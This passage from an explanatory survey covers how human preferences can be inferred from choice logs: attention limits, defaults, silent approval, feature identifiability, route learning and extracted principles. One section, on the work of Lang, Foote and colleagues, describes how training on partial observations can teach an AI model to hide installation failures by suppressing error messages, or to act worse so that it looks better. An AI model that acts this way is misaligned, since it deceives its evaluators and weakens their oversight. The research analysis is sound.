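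An operator can expose this bias by making the trusted option fail repeatedly. We can represent Ana's belief about Fast by counts of successes and failures. If she starts with 5 successes and 1 failure, she expects Fast to work 83% of the time. The operator then makes it fail 16 times in a row. Without bias, her counts become 5 and 17, and she expects it to work 23% of the time. If her bias makes her count every failure as a success, the counts become 21 and 1, and her estimate rises to 95%. The operator can then watch whether she chooses Fast again. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of failures is enough to make this test as reliable as desired, if the biased person starts out confident enough in the option.

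Their formula for the number of failures is very conservative. In a simulation where it gave 260, the test reached 95% accuracy after 16 rounds. A gentler version, which spoils the option only when the user chooses it herself, took 27 rounds but caused an unbiased user only about 10 failures. However, the bias in this simulation was extreme, as the biased user would initially have noticed only about one failure in 3,600. For a user who would have noticed one in nine, the gentler version did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the original, forced version took 24.

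The same test can miss a fixed perceptual bias. If Ana overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she recognises every deliberate failure, as an unbiased person would, so the test can't distinguish them. With v at 0.3, as in the table, she mistakes about 5 of the 16 failures for successes and expects Fast to work about 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the unbiased person. Their behaviour will differ, but Biechy and colleagues haven't worked out how reliable a test based on this difference would be.

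They also tried Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in both roles. As an observer with only the list of actions, its accuracy was at chance level. Adding information about the deliberate failures raised its accuracy to 68% with the forced test and 55% with the gentler one. Its confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. At best, the score was higher for a biased user than for an unbiased one 92% of the time.

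As a simulated user, the model always reported successes correctly, but sometimes reported a failure as a success. It did this more often when the option had a good track record, up to 35% of the time. Biechy and colleagues consider this close to their definition of confirmation bias. But the model still recognised most failures, so its bias was much weaker than those in the simulations. The deliberate-failure test might therefore not work well on a user like this.

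Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation can detect confirmation bias, and which interventions would reveal a fixed bias when v is above 0. They haven't tested the method on people, who might persist with a failing option out of habit or abandon it out of annoyance. Sixteen failures in a row would drive many users away, and they think fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that have the user's consent and use counter-evidence she can verify. For example, the tester could show Ana real test results for code she trusts and see whether she changes her mind.

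### Wanting something one can't see

Ana wants code without security flaws, not just code in which she notices none. She may also want her colleagues to understand the code, which depends on what happens in their minds. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "the pointers problem" for the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue such things. People value things in their own models of the world, and they can't observe many of those things. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a summary of this argument, warns that an AI system trained only on people's rankings of possible worlds will optimise their estimates of what they value rather than the things themselves. It could then treat suffering as acceptable as long as nobody can see it.

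*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge an AI system's work from partial information. Suppose an AI assistant installs software on Ana's computer, first the drivers and then the main program, and she judges its work by the log. For Ana, a failed installation is 5 points worse than stopping after the drivers. It is 6 points worse if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing the error message, because she then can't fix it immediately.

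If the log ends after the drivers, Ana doesn't know whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she assigns probability h to a hidden failure, her expected loss is 6h, compared with 5 for a visible failure. She therefore prefers this log whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%. Even if she is 80% sure the assistant hid a failure, she will rate the log above one that shows an error message. Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors.

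If Ana's suspicion is above 83%, training can go wrong in another way. Suppose the installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after the drivers. A log that ends there looks worse to her than a visible failure, so the assistant will learn to attempt the installation to avoid looking dishonest. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the system does something worse to make a better impression. They call the other pattern, where the system's work looks better than it is, *deceptive inflation*.

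They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong in their model, if the evaluator's choices are noisily rational and what she sees depends only on what happened. Let J be the true average value of a system's behaviour and J_obs how valuable it looks. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. With unlimited data, training picks the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If this behaviour has a lower J than the best one, the left side must be larger for it, so E⁺ must be higher, E⁻ lower, or both.

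### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

An analyst who knows what Ana believes can treat her feedback as a response to what she thought had happened. If she praises the assistant because she believes it installed the program, her praise is evidence that she values having it installed, even if the installation failed. Lang and colleagues show that this method sometimes recovers her values well enough to find the best behaviour. In those cases, small errors in the analyst's account of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

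In other cases, some ambiguity remains. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, and Ana considers the two equally likely. Her feedback determines only the average of the values she places on these two outcomes. If we add 100 to the value of success with messages off and subtract 100 from the value of success with messages on, the average doesn't change. An analyst could therefore conclude that she strongly prefers error messages switched off, and a system trained on that conclusion would learn to hide its failures.

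More varied examples can remove such ambiguities. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge an output by its features, such as whether the code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. The output's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the features they believe the output has.

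Suppose Ana rates several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. She never believes she is looking at vulnerable code, so her ratings are consistent with any attitude towards vulnerabilities, even liking them. Now suppose she rates the code with the hidden flaw at 5, then gives −15 to another piece that seems to her equally good except for a vulnerability she notices. An analyst who knows what she believed in both cases can infer that a vulnerability is worth −20 to her, and can then correctly value the first piece at −15, although she rated it at 5.

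In general, Lang and Forré show that the analyst can infer the value of any output whose true features are a weighted sum of the features Ana believed she saw in the examples. But the analyst must know which features Ana cares about and which she believed each example had. An adoption log contains neither, and a solver trained only on sorting routines has no other source for them.

Lang and Forré therefore prove that a less demanding requirement is enough. The analyst can use a broader model of Ana's beliefs, as long as it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and her feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the analyst may need more varied examples. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts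 people use. This would work if a simple linear formula could translate those representations into Ana's concepts and also match her mistaken beliefs, such as her impression that the vulnerable code was safe.

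## Options people never saw and approval that was never recorded

Ana may understand every version she reads and still adopt Clear only because she never scrolled down to Fast. Her log entry lists all three versions and marks Clear as adopted, just as it would if she had compared them all and liked Clear best. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, point out that we can explain any choice by assuming the person considered only the option she took. If we allow that assumption, even a complete log of menus and choices is compatible with all six rankings of the versions, including those that put Clear last.

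### What removing an option can reveal

To learn anything about Ana's preferences, we have to assume something about her attention. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that if a person doesn't notice an option, removing it from the menu doesn't change which other options she notices. They call attention that works this way an *attention filter*. Someone who reads only the first page of search results has one, as does someone who compares only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car. The assumption also fits a person who carefully decides which options are worth inspecting. Removing an option she has already ruled out gives her no reason to change which others she inspects, unless she learns something from the removal.

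Suppose Ana takes Clear from the full menu, but takes Fast when the solver leaves out Short. Removing Short changed her choice, so it must have changed what she noticed, which it could do only if she had noticed Short. She took Clear anyway, so she prefers Clear to Short. If we assumed that she reads every option, these two choices would be inconsistent. If we assume only an attention filter, such reversals are the only direct evidence of her preferences. Perfectly consistent choices would teach us nothing about her ranking, because she may have looked only at what she took.

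Attention can also vary from day to day. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. If μ(T|S) is the probability that she considers exactly the set T when the menu is S, then for any option b outside T,

μ(T|S) ≤ μ(T|S without b).

Cattaneo and colleagues assume *monotonic attention*, which means that when a version is missing, Ana is at least as likely to consider any given set of the other versions. Suppose she takes Clear 50% of the time from the full menu, but only 35% of the time when Short is missing. Under this assumption, she takes Clear from the full menu without considering Short at most 35% of the time, because she would consider the same sets, and take Clear from them, at least as often with Short missing. So at least 15% of the time she considers both and takes Clear, which means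 she prefers Clear to Short. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that, under monotonic attention alone, no other preferences can be inferred from choice rates beyond those that follow from such drops and chains of them.

This rule gives the right answer for a marketing effect in which adding an inferior product makes a better one more popular. An analyst can infer from the choice rates alone that the added product is worse than the one that became more popular.

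Stronger assumptions about attention allow more inferences about preferences, but they can be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a shopper who likes product C best, then A, then B. She uses two search engines on several devices, and often sees only the first one or two results. She chooses A 50% of the time when all three products are available, but only 15% of the time when B is missing. Under monotonic attention, this drop correctly implies that she prefers A to B, but does not determine where C ranks. A more specific model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, also fits her choice rates, but it implies that C, her favourite, is the worst of the three.

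The cautious approach often recovers very little. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) analysed an experiment in which 113 students in Japan chose among ten plans for receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. Each student chose from 20 menus of two to eight plans. With attention filters alone, the analysis recovered no preferences for 63% of the students. The attention-filter assumption was also very hard to contradict, since about 96% of simulated students who chose at random satisfied it.

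Assuming that everyone considered at least two plans made a large difference. If Ana considers at least two versions and takes Clear from a menu of three, she must prefer it to Fast, Short or both, and her other choices may show which. In the experiment, this assumption revealed at least 5 of each student's 45 possible comparisons, and 9 on average, about a third of what full attention would have revealed. The assumption still fitted the choices of 99% of the students, but only 46% of the random choosers.

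If a coding assistant shows one suggestion at a time, the assumption that the programmer considered at least two options means that she thought about both using the suggestion and doing without it. This assumption is false if she accepts suggestions by reflex.

### When the analyst has the wrong menu

Sometimes the log doesn't record the menu. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, treat missing menus and limited attention as the same problem. They assume only that each person chose from at least a minimum number of options. If Ana chose Clear from at least two of the three versions, it can't be her least favourite, because she passed over something worse. In general, if she chose from at least k of n versions, her choice is among her best n − k + 1, which rules out nothing when k = 1.

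The same reasoning limits what a group's preferences can be. If 40% of programmers adopt Short and each chose from at least two versions, at most 60% can rank Short last. This holds even if the versions people see depend on their preferences, as when the solver shows Fast mainly to people who like speed.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 111,890 American households choosing among five car insurance deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays). Sales agents may have quoted only some of the five, and households may have ignored others, so the researchers assumed only that each household chose from at least three. They estimated that, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss of $100.

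Two other models, based on specific assumptions about how menus arise, gave ranges of $115 to $117 and $211 to $216. Both ranges are much narrower than the cautious estimate, but they don't overlap, so at least one is narrow because of a false assumption. With a further assumption about menu size, Barseghyan and colleagues also found that more than three in four households must have chosen from fewer than five deductibles.

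An analyst who is wrong about which options a person saw can infer the opposite of what that person wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

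They tested such errors in simulations where a person shows a robot a route across a grid containing lava. She picks the best route on her own menu, but the robot interprets her choice as if she had picked from a different menu. The table shows how much worse the robot then did, measured by her true rewards, than a robot that knew her menu. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

| How the assumed menu differs from hers | Where the best route is | Average loss |
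|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | On both menus | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | On both menus | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | On both menus | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | Only on the assumed menu | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only on the assumed menu | 2.059 |

The first two losses cancel out because swapping the two menus turns one error into the other, and the person picks the same route from both. The last row is much worse because her choice can be the worst route on the assumed menu. In one case, she had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she had rejected shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long journeys.

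The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm, but the largest loss was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues generated the menus at random, so the averages don't show how much harm such errors do in practice.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a menu that is too large rather than too small, which makes the worst case less likely. This advice is less helpful with inattentive people, because a log that lists versions Ana never read already describes too large a menu. In a more realistic test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly added one route to this menu, which avoided the lava, and the loss was 0.666.

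A person can also read every option but overlook some features. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, ran an experiment that controlled how much each feature was worth to participants. They reacted much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. So if a solver labels each version with its running time, Ana may start to choose as if she cared more about speed, even though her goals and knowledge have not changed.

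### When accepting is the easiest thing to do

Ana can accept a suggestion with one keystroke, but if she declines it, she may have to write the routine herself. She may therefore accept some suggestions only because accepting is easier. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for such cases that uses variation in the default, the option a person gets if she does nothing.

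In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. The method relies on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't affect which option a customer prefers.
- Which default a customer gets is unrelated to how she would choose, as when the company assigns defaults at random.
- A customer who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
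- A default can draw customers towards itself but never pushes them away.

The 40% who opt in would also share their data if sharing were the default, so they prefer to share. The 35% who opt out would also keep their data private if privacy were the default, so they prefer privacy. The remaining 25% accept whichever default they get. Among customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share. Among all customers, between 40% and 65% prefer to share, depending on what the remaining 25% want. The company can calculate these figures even if it observes each customer only once.

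The fourth assumption is important. Suppose the solver inserts either Clear or Fast by default, and programmers can switch. Say 40% always end up with Clear, 30% keep the default, and 30% always switch away from it. Then 70% end up with Clear under either default. But if everyone in the last two groups prefers Fast, 60% of programmers prefer Fast. Goldin and Reck prove more generally that most people can prefer one option even if most choose the other under every default.

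To narrow the range for the whole population, an analyst has to know how people who follow defaults differ from those who don't. The analyst can compare people with similar observable characteristics, but the two groups may still differ in ways the data don't show. In Goldin and Reck's data on company pension plans, employees whose choice depended on the default were more likely to prefer enrolment than other employees, so it would have been a mistake to assume that both groups had the same preferences.

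Researchers can also vary how easily people are swayed by the default, for example by putting them under time pressure. This works only if the pressure doesn't change what people want. A deadline may give Ana a good reason to want Fast, so time pressure would be a poor way to test her.

An analyst also has to decide which kinds of effort count as part of the default. If Ana keeps a version because she can't be bothered to press a key, her choice isn't evidence of which code she wants. If she keeps it because writing her own would take an hour, saving that hour is one of her reasons for wanting it. The analyst can use Goldin and Reck's method to remove the effect of the keystroke, but should still count the hour saved as part of the version's value to Ana.

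### Approval that leaves no trace

People can also like an output and do nothing that a log records. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act. Suppose Ana likes 80% of a chatbot's answers and copies 30% of those she likes. Ben likes only 30% but copies 80% of those. Their copy rates are

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

However long the log gets, it shows a rate of 24% for both of them. From this rate alone, we can conclude only that each likes at least 24% of the answers.

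The method that Wang and colleagues propose, ImplicitRM, estimates which uncopied answers users liked:

1. One network estimates how likely the user is to like an answer, and another how likely she is to act.
2. From these estimates, the method calculates, for each uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it and the probability that she was inclined to act.
3. It trains both networks using these probabilities in place of the missing labels, then repeats the process.

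Ana left 76% of answers uncopied. She liked but didn't copy 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all answers, so the probability that she liked an uncopied answer is 0.56/0.76, or 74%. For Ben, it is 0.06/0.76, or 8%. A method that starts from the wrong explanation will therefore badly misjudge how likely it is that a person liked an answer they didn't copy.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the probabilities calculated in the second step are correct, their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective one would use if users had stated all their opinions. But copy rates alone can't establish that these probabilities are correct. The formulas treat liking and acting symmetrically, so swapping the two networks' estimates gives the same predicted copy rates and fits the log equally well. Other information is needed to determine which estimate is about liking.

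Wang and colleagues used three public data sets of rated answers to simulate copying, then compared the trained models' scores with the actual ratings. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Data set | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
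| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM also had a higher R² than 14 other methods on all three data sets. Its advantage was greatest when people rarely copied the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simple approach was about 0.65 when people copied 10% of the answers they liked, but only 0.10 when they copied 90%.

These results show that treating silence as dislike can be a serious mistake. They are weaker evidence that the method would work on real logs, because the simulated users' inclination to act depended only on whether they liked the answer. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with a different pattern, in which people copy good factual answers but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation. If a real log contains mostly casual conversation, the method has to infer from the text and the copies alone that people were satisfied but had no reason to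 copy.

The method also assumes that people copy only what they like. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. A programmer might also copy a routine to ask a colleague why it doesn't work.

### Records of adopted outputs only

The least informative logs contain only the outputs that people adopted. Suppose a solver shows programmers one version at a time, and Fast makes up 75% of adoptions and Clear 25%. The ratio between them depends on both offers and acceptance rates:

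adoptions of Fast / adoptions of Clear = (offers of Fast × acceptance rate of Fast) / (offers of Clear × acceptance rate of Clear).

Each row of the table produces the same log. If the solver offered both versions equally often, programmers accepted Fast at three times the rate of Clear, but the log doesn't show how high either rate was. Without knowing how often the solver offered each version, we can't work out even the ratio.

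| Offers, Fast to Clear | Acceptance rate of Fast | Acceptance rate of Clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 1 to 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 20% | 60% |

Under noisy rationality, programmers in the first row, who accept Fast 90% of the time, prefer it to having no suggestion, while those in the second row, who accept it 30% of the time, would rather have none. Fast's lead over Clear in utility also shrinks, from 3.04 in log-odds to 1.35. In the last row, programmers prefer Clear, although Fast makes up most of the log.

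If we know that the solver made equal numbers of offers, a count of all offers is enough to tell the first two rows apart. With 1,000 offers, there would be 600 adoptions in the first case and 200 in the second. The operator doesn't have to store any of the rejected code.

The problem can grow if a solver learns from which versions people adopt. Suppose programmers accept Fast 50% of the time and Clear 40% of the time. The solver starts with equal offers, then each month offers the versions in proportion to the previous month's adoptions. The ratio of Fast to Clear adoptions is 1.25 to 1 in the first month and grows by a factor of 1.25 each month, so by the tenth month it is more than 9 to 1. An analyst who assumed equal offers would conclude that programmers strongly prefer Fast, although their acceptance rates never changed.

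### What randomised offers would recover

If the operator randomises which version the solver offers and records the chance of each offer, the analyst can work out the ratio of acceptance rates from a log of adoptions alone. With the number of offers as well, the analyst can work out the rates themselves. Randomising which versions appear together can also reveal preferences under limited attention, because the analyst can check whether people take Clear less often when Short is missing.

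*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a full experiment of this kind can recover. The experiment collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online, covering every possible menu of the options. Participants had to solve a small task to understand each option, and the task had three levels of difficulty. Every menu also included an inferior default that took no effort to understand.

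A limited-attention model, in which people may not consider every option, could explain the choices at all three levels of difficulty with the same preferences. An analyst who assumed that everyone considered the whole menu would have concluded that preferences changed with the difficulty of the task. According to the limited-attention model, 24% of people may have chosen something worse than their best option when the task was hardest, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

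Aguiar and colleagues prove that, once the analyst has chosen a type of attention model, data from every menu with such a default uniquely determine how often people consider each set of options. If some people consider the whole menu, the analyst can also learn as much about preferences as under full attention. For a solver, adopting nothing is the natural default, but it takes effort if the programmer then has to write the code. Data from every menu would also be hard to collect, because ten versions make 45 menus of two and 1,013 menus of two or more. Many of these would leave out the version a programmer wanted.

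Randomising the order requires fewer menus. Copilot Arena did this with its two completions, and users took the upper one 86% of the time. We can apply Goldin and Reck's reasoning if we assume that being on top never makes a completion less attractive. Let f be the share of votes in which the user would have taken whichever completion was on top. In the remaining votes, the preferred completion was on top half the time, so

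f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, which gives f = 0.72.

The order therefore decided about 72% of the votes, and only 28% reflected a preference between the completions. Half of those 28% are votes for the lower completion, which we can identify individually. The other half are votes for the upper completion, and we can't tell them apart from the votes that the order decided. Without randomisation, users might have chosen the upper completion so often because the software put the better one there.

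Randomisation can also help to interpret silence. Suppose the operator gives a random group of users a more prominent copy button, and their copy rate is 48% instead of the usual 24%. If the button affects only how readily people copy answers they like, they must like at least 48% of the answers. This rules out Ben's explanation, in which users like only 30%, but is compatible with Ana's. To estimate the actual figure, the operator could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer. If 80% say yes, users with the original button copy about 30% of the answers they like. But some users will ignore the question, and the operator would again have to guess what their silence means.

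## How much of human goals choices in one narrow domain can show

Suppose that Ana reads every version the solver offers and judges each one correctly, that the log records every menu, and that an analyst knows how noisy her choices are. The analyst can then work out how strongly she prefers one sorting routine to another. But most of Ana's goals have nothing to do with sorting routines, and those that do influence her choices may be impossible to tell apart.

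### Which preferences the offered outputs can reveal

A common model treats the utility of an output as a weighted sum of its features:

u(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₙφₙ(x).

Here φⱼ(x) measures feature j of output x, such as how many seconds it saves, and the weight θⱼ is how much Ana cares about that feature. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine this model with the logit rule. They point out that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably does so for the small classes, but a standard preference model treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason.

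Suppose the solver offers x and y, and let δⱼ be the difference φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(y). With the precision fixed at 1, the log-odds that Ana takes x are θ₁δ₁ + … + θₙδₙ. Unlimited data give the exact log-odds, so each pair of versions provides one linear equation for the weights. If we write the differences for each pair as a row of a matrix D, and the log-odds as a column ℓ, the equations together are

Dθ = ℓ.

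If a second set of weights θ′ also fits, subtracting one set of equations from the other gives D(θ − θ′) = 0. The weights are therefore unique exactly when Dw = 0 only for w = 0. This means D has rank n, so the solver must have offered n pairs whose differences are linearly independent.

An analyst can sometimes recover one weight even if the others cannot be determined. If Dw = 0 has a solution in which wⱼ is not zero, we can change Ana's weight on feature j and adjust her other weights so that all her choice rates stay the same. Such a solution exists exactly when column j of D is a weighted sum of the other columns. The *rank condition* for a single weight is therefore that the feature varies between the offered outputs and that the other features do not fully account for its variation.

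Suppose a routine that is one second faster than another is always ten lines shorter too, and Ana chooses it 73% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 1, so her weight on each second saved plus ten times her weight on each line saved must equal 1. All four explanations in the table satisfy this equation.

| What Ana cares about | Weight per second saved | Weight per line saved | 1 second faster, 10 lines shorter | 2 seconds faster, 20 lines shorter | 1 second faster, 10 lines longer |
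|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only speed | 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Only brevity | 0 | 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.05 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| Brevity, and she dislikes speed | −1 | 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 5% |

A single fast but long routine would distinguish these explanations. If the solver never produces one, more choices don't help. More choices also help little if length and speed are only slightly independent. Suppose some pairs differ by 10 lines for every second of difference in running time, and others by 10.1. Someone who cares only about brevity would take the shorter routine 73.1% of the time in the first case and 73.3% in the second. It would take hundreds of thousands of choices to distinguish her from someone who cares only about speed.

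If a feature never varies among the outputs people choose between, its column in the matrix of feature differences is all zeros, so its weight could be anything. The features that matter most to people may be the ones that never vary, because developers try to make sure that every output has them. For example, if a solver offers only computer-verified proofs, mathematicians' choices among them don't show how much they care about correctness.

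The condition is also hard to meet when options have many features. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent each option by 4,096 numbers taken from a language model. Fifty choices provide at most 50 independent equations, which leaves at least 4,046 dimensions undetermined. To reduce the unknowns, they have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, then condense these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, using only these dimensions improved predictions of new choices. The dimensions covered only 14 to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines. The method therefore assumes that people ignore most of the differences between options, and this assumption comes from the language model rather than the choices.

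### Who decides what varies

Whoever generates the options determines which preferences people can express. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *measurable preferences* for the features that differ between the chatbot answers in a data set. In two of the data sets it covers, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with topics such as abortion at all. Those in Community Alignment came from one model, which was asked for four answers that reflected diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. An analyst could check for such differences before asking anyone to choose.

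In an artificial test, researchers can make sure that the rank condition holds. For *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin created 200 cover letters for a software job with 18 known features, such as years of experience and number of programming languages. They made the features almost independent so that each could be recovered separately. They then asked a language model how pairs of letters differed, fitted a choice model to its answers, and recovered all 16 features they were looking for. One of the two they left out, overall skill coverage, was a combination of the individual skills, so it could not have had a separate weight. In real code, nobody controls the features this way, so fast routines may tend to be longer or shorter than slow ones.

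### Predicting choices the record doesn't contain

An analyst can sometimes predict new choices without knowing all the weights. The prediction for a new pair is unique exactly when its differences are a weighted sum of the rows of D. In the table, all four explanations give the same prediction for the routine that is 2 seconds faster and 20 lines shorter, because those differences are double the observed ones. They give different predictions for the fast but long routine, because its differences are not a weighted sum of the rows.

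Economists use this kind of extrapolation to predict the effects of new policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little over time to show directly what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. The study found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Prices already differ between cars, so such predictions are possible if buyers respond to a tax only as part of the price. If people also dislike taxes themselves, the old data may not show how much.

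Some situations differ in kind from everyday ones. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are informative only about choices people actually face, so it is hard to learn from them what people would want in rare but morally important cases such as emergencies. An analyst could not predict from Ana's record of choosing between working routines whether she would shut down the whole ordering system to protect her customers' data.

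Extrapolation also assumes that the weights stay the same in the new setting. Movva and colleagues found that several preferences reverse between data sets. Flippant jokes make an answer more popular on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but less popular in HH-RLHF, a data set for training helpful and harmless assistants. Different people made the choices in each data set, so the reversal may reflect the people, the setting or both.

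In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability reduced an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions people had asked. Dislike of environmental protection would be a surprising explanation, since 75% of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model that applied the same negative weight to questions about the environment would incorrectly predict what these people want.

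### From a preferred routine to a purpose

Even a complete set of weights doesn't reveal Ana's purpose. She may need fast sorting for a shop's checkout page, for a trading system or to win a programming contest. If the routines differ only in speed, brevity and readability, her project can affect her choices only through the weights she gives these three features. We therefore can't use her choices to tell apart projects that lead to the same weights. Separating ends from means is also a problem within a sequence of choices, but it is larger here because the end may lie entirely outside the domain.

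An analyst with a list of candidate purposes can still make progress in working out which one a person has, a task researchers call *goal recognition*. One approach is a Bayesian model by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, illustrates it with Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. The model starts with a probability for each combination of wants and beliefs, then adjusts it according to how well that combination explains what he did. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

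Choices can quickly narrow a short list of possible goals. Suppose Ana is writing either a checkout page or an example for a programming course. She would choose Fast over Clear 80% of the time for the checkout page and 20% of the time for the course example. If the two goals are equally likely at first, each choice of Fast multiplies the odds that she is writing the checkout page by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each choice of Clear divides them by 4. If she is writing the checkout page, nine choices will usually bring those odds above 1,000 to 1.

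If the trading system is also on the list, and she would take Fast 80% of the time for that too, her choices change the odds of both projects equally and never help to distinguish them. If she is actually preparing for a contest that isn't on the list, the analyst may become almost certain of a wrong answer. The choices can only rank the candidates. The analyst has to look elsewhere for the list itself and for any reason to prefer one candidate to another that predicts the same choices.

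### What millions of driving routes recovered

Driving offers a much larger record than sorting routines. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the Google Maps route model, trained on 110 million routes from a two-week period. The data included each trip's destination, so the model had to learn only how people like to get there and could not learn why they were going.

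The developers compared a hand-designed system, which picks the fastest route but penalises features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, with several learned reward functions. Some used only general road features, such as travel time, distance and surface. Others also gave each stretch of road its own reward, for a total of about 360 million parameters worldwide. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a driver's entire route in nine cities.

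| Method | Routes predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with penalties set by hand | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Separate reward for each stretch of road | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate rewards combined | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the combined model predicted 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-designed system, a relative improvement of about 16%. For scooters and mopeds, the improvement was 24% in the cities with data.

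Much of this gain came from the separate rewards, which are hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-designed system therefore avoided the road, but drivers used it. The model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which improves the directions because it corrects for the map's error, not because drivers especially like the road.

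Other rewards would fit the same routes, as is usual in inverse reinforcement learning, so the developers use extra constraints to pick one. The rank condition shows one source of this ambiguity. If two consecutive stretches of road have no junction between them, drivers always use both or neither, so only the sum of their rewards can affect which route drivers choose. The developers merged such stretches to save memory, which loses nothing if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

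The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation. Some drivers may have followed a suggested route without comparing it with others, in which case the model partly learned the app's earlier recommendations. Models trained in one region predicted less well in others. The developers take this as a sign of local preferences, but regional differences in map errors or road conditions could also explain it. They concede that even after careful filtering, some learned rewards do not reflect what users prefer.

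### Principles extracted from chatbot preferences

Rewards for millions of roads are hard to interpret, so some researchers try to describe the reasons for choices in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer people preferred in each pair. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers merge similar principles, test how well each one predicts the choices, and keep the best as a *constitution*. A language model then uses the constitution to predict which answer people preferred in other pairs.

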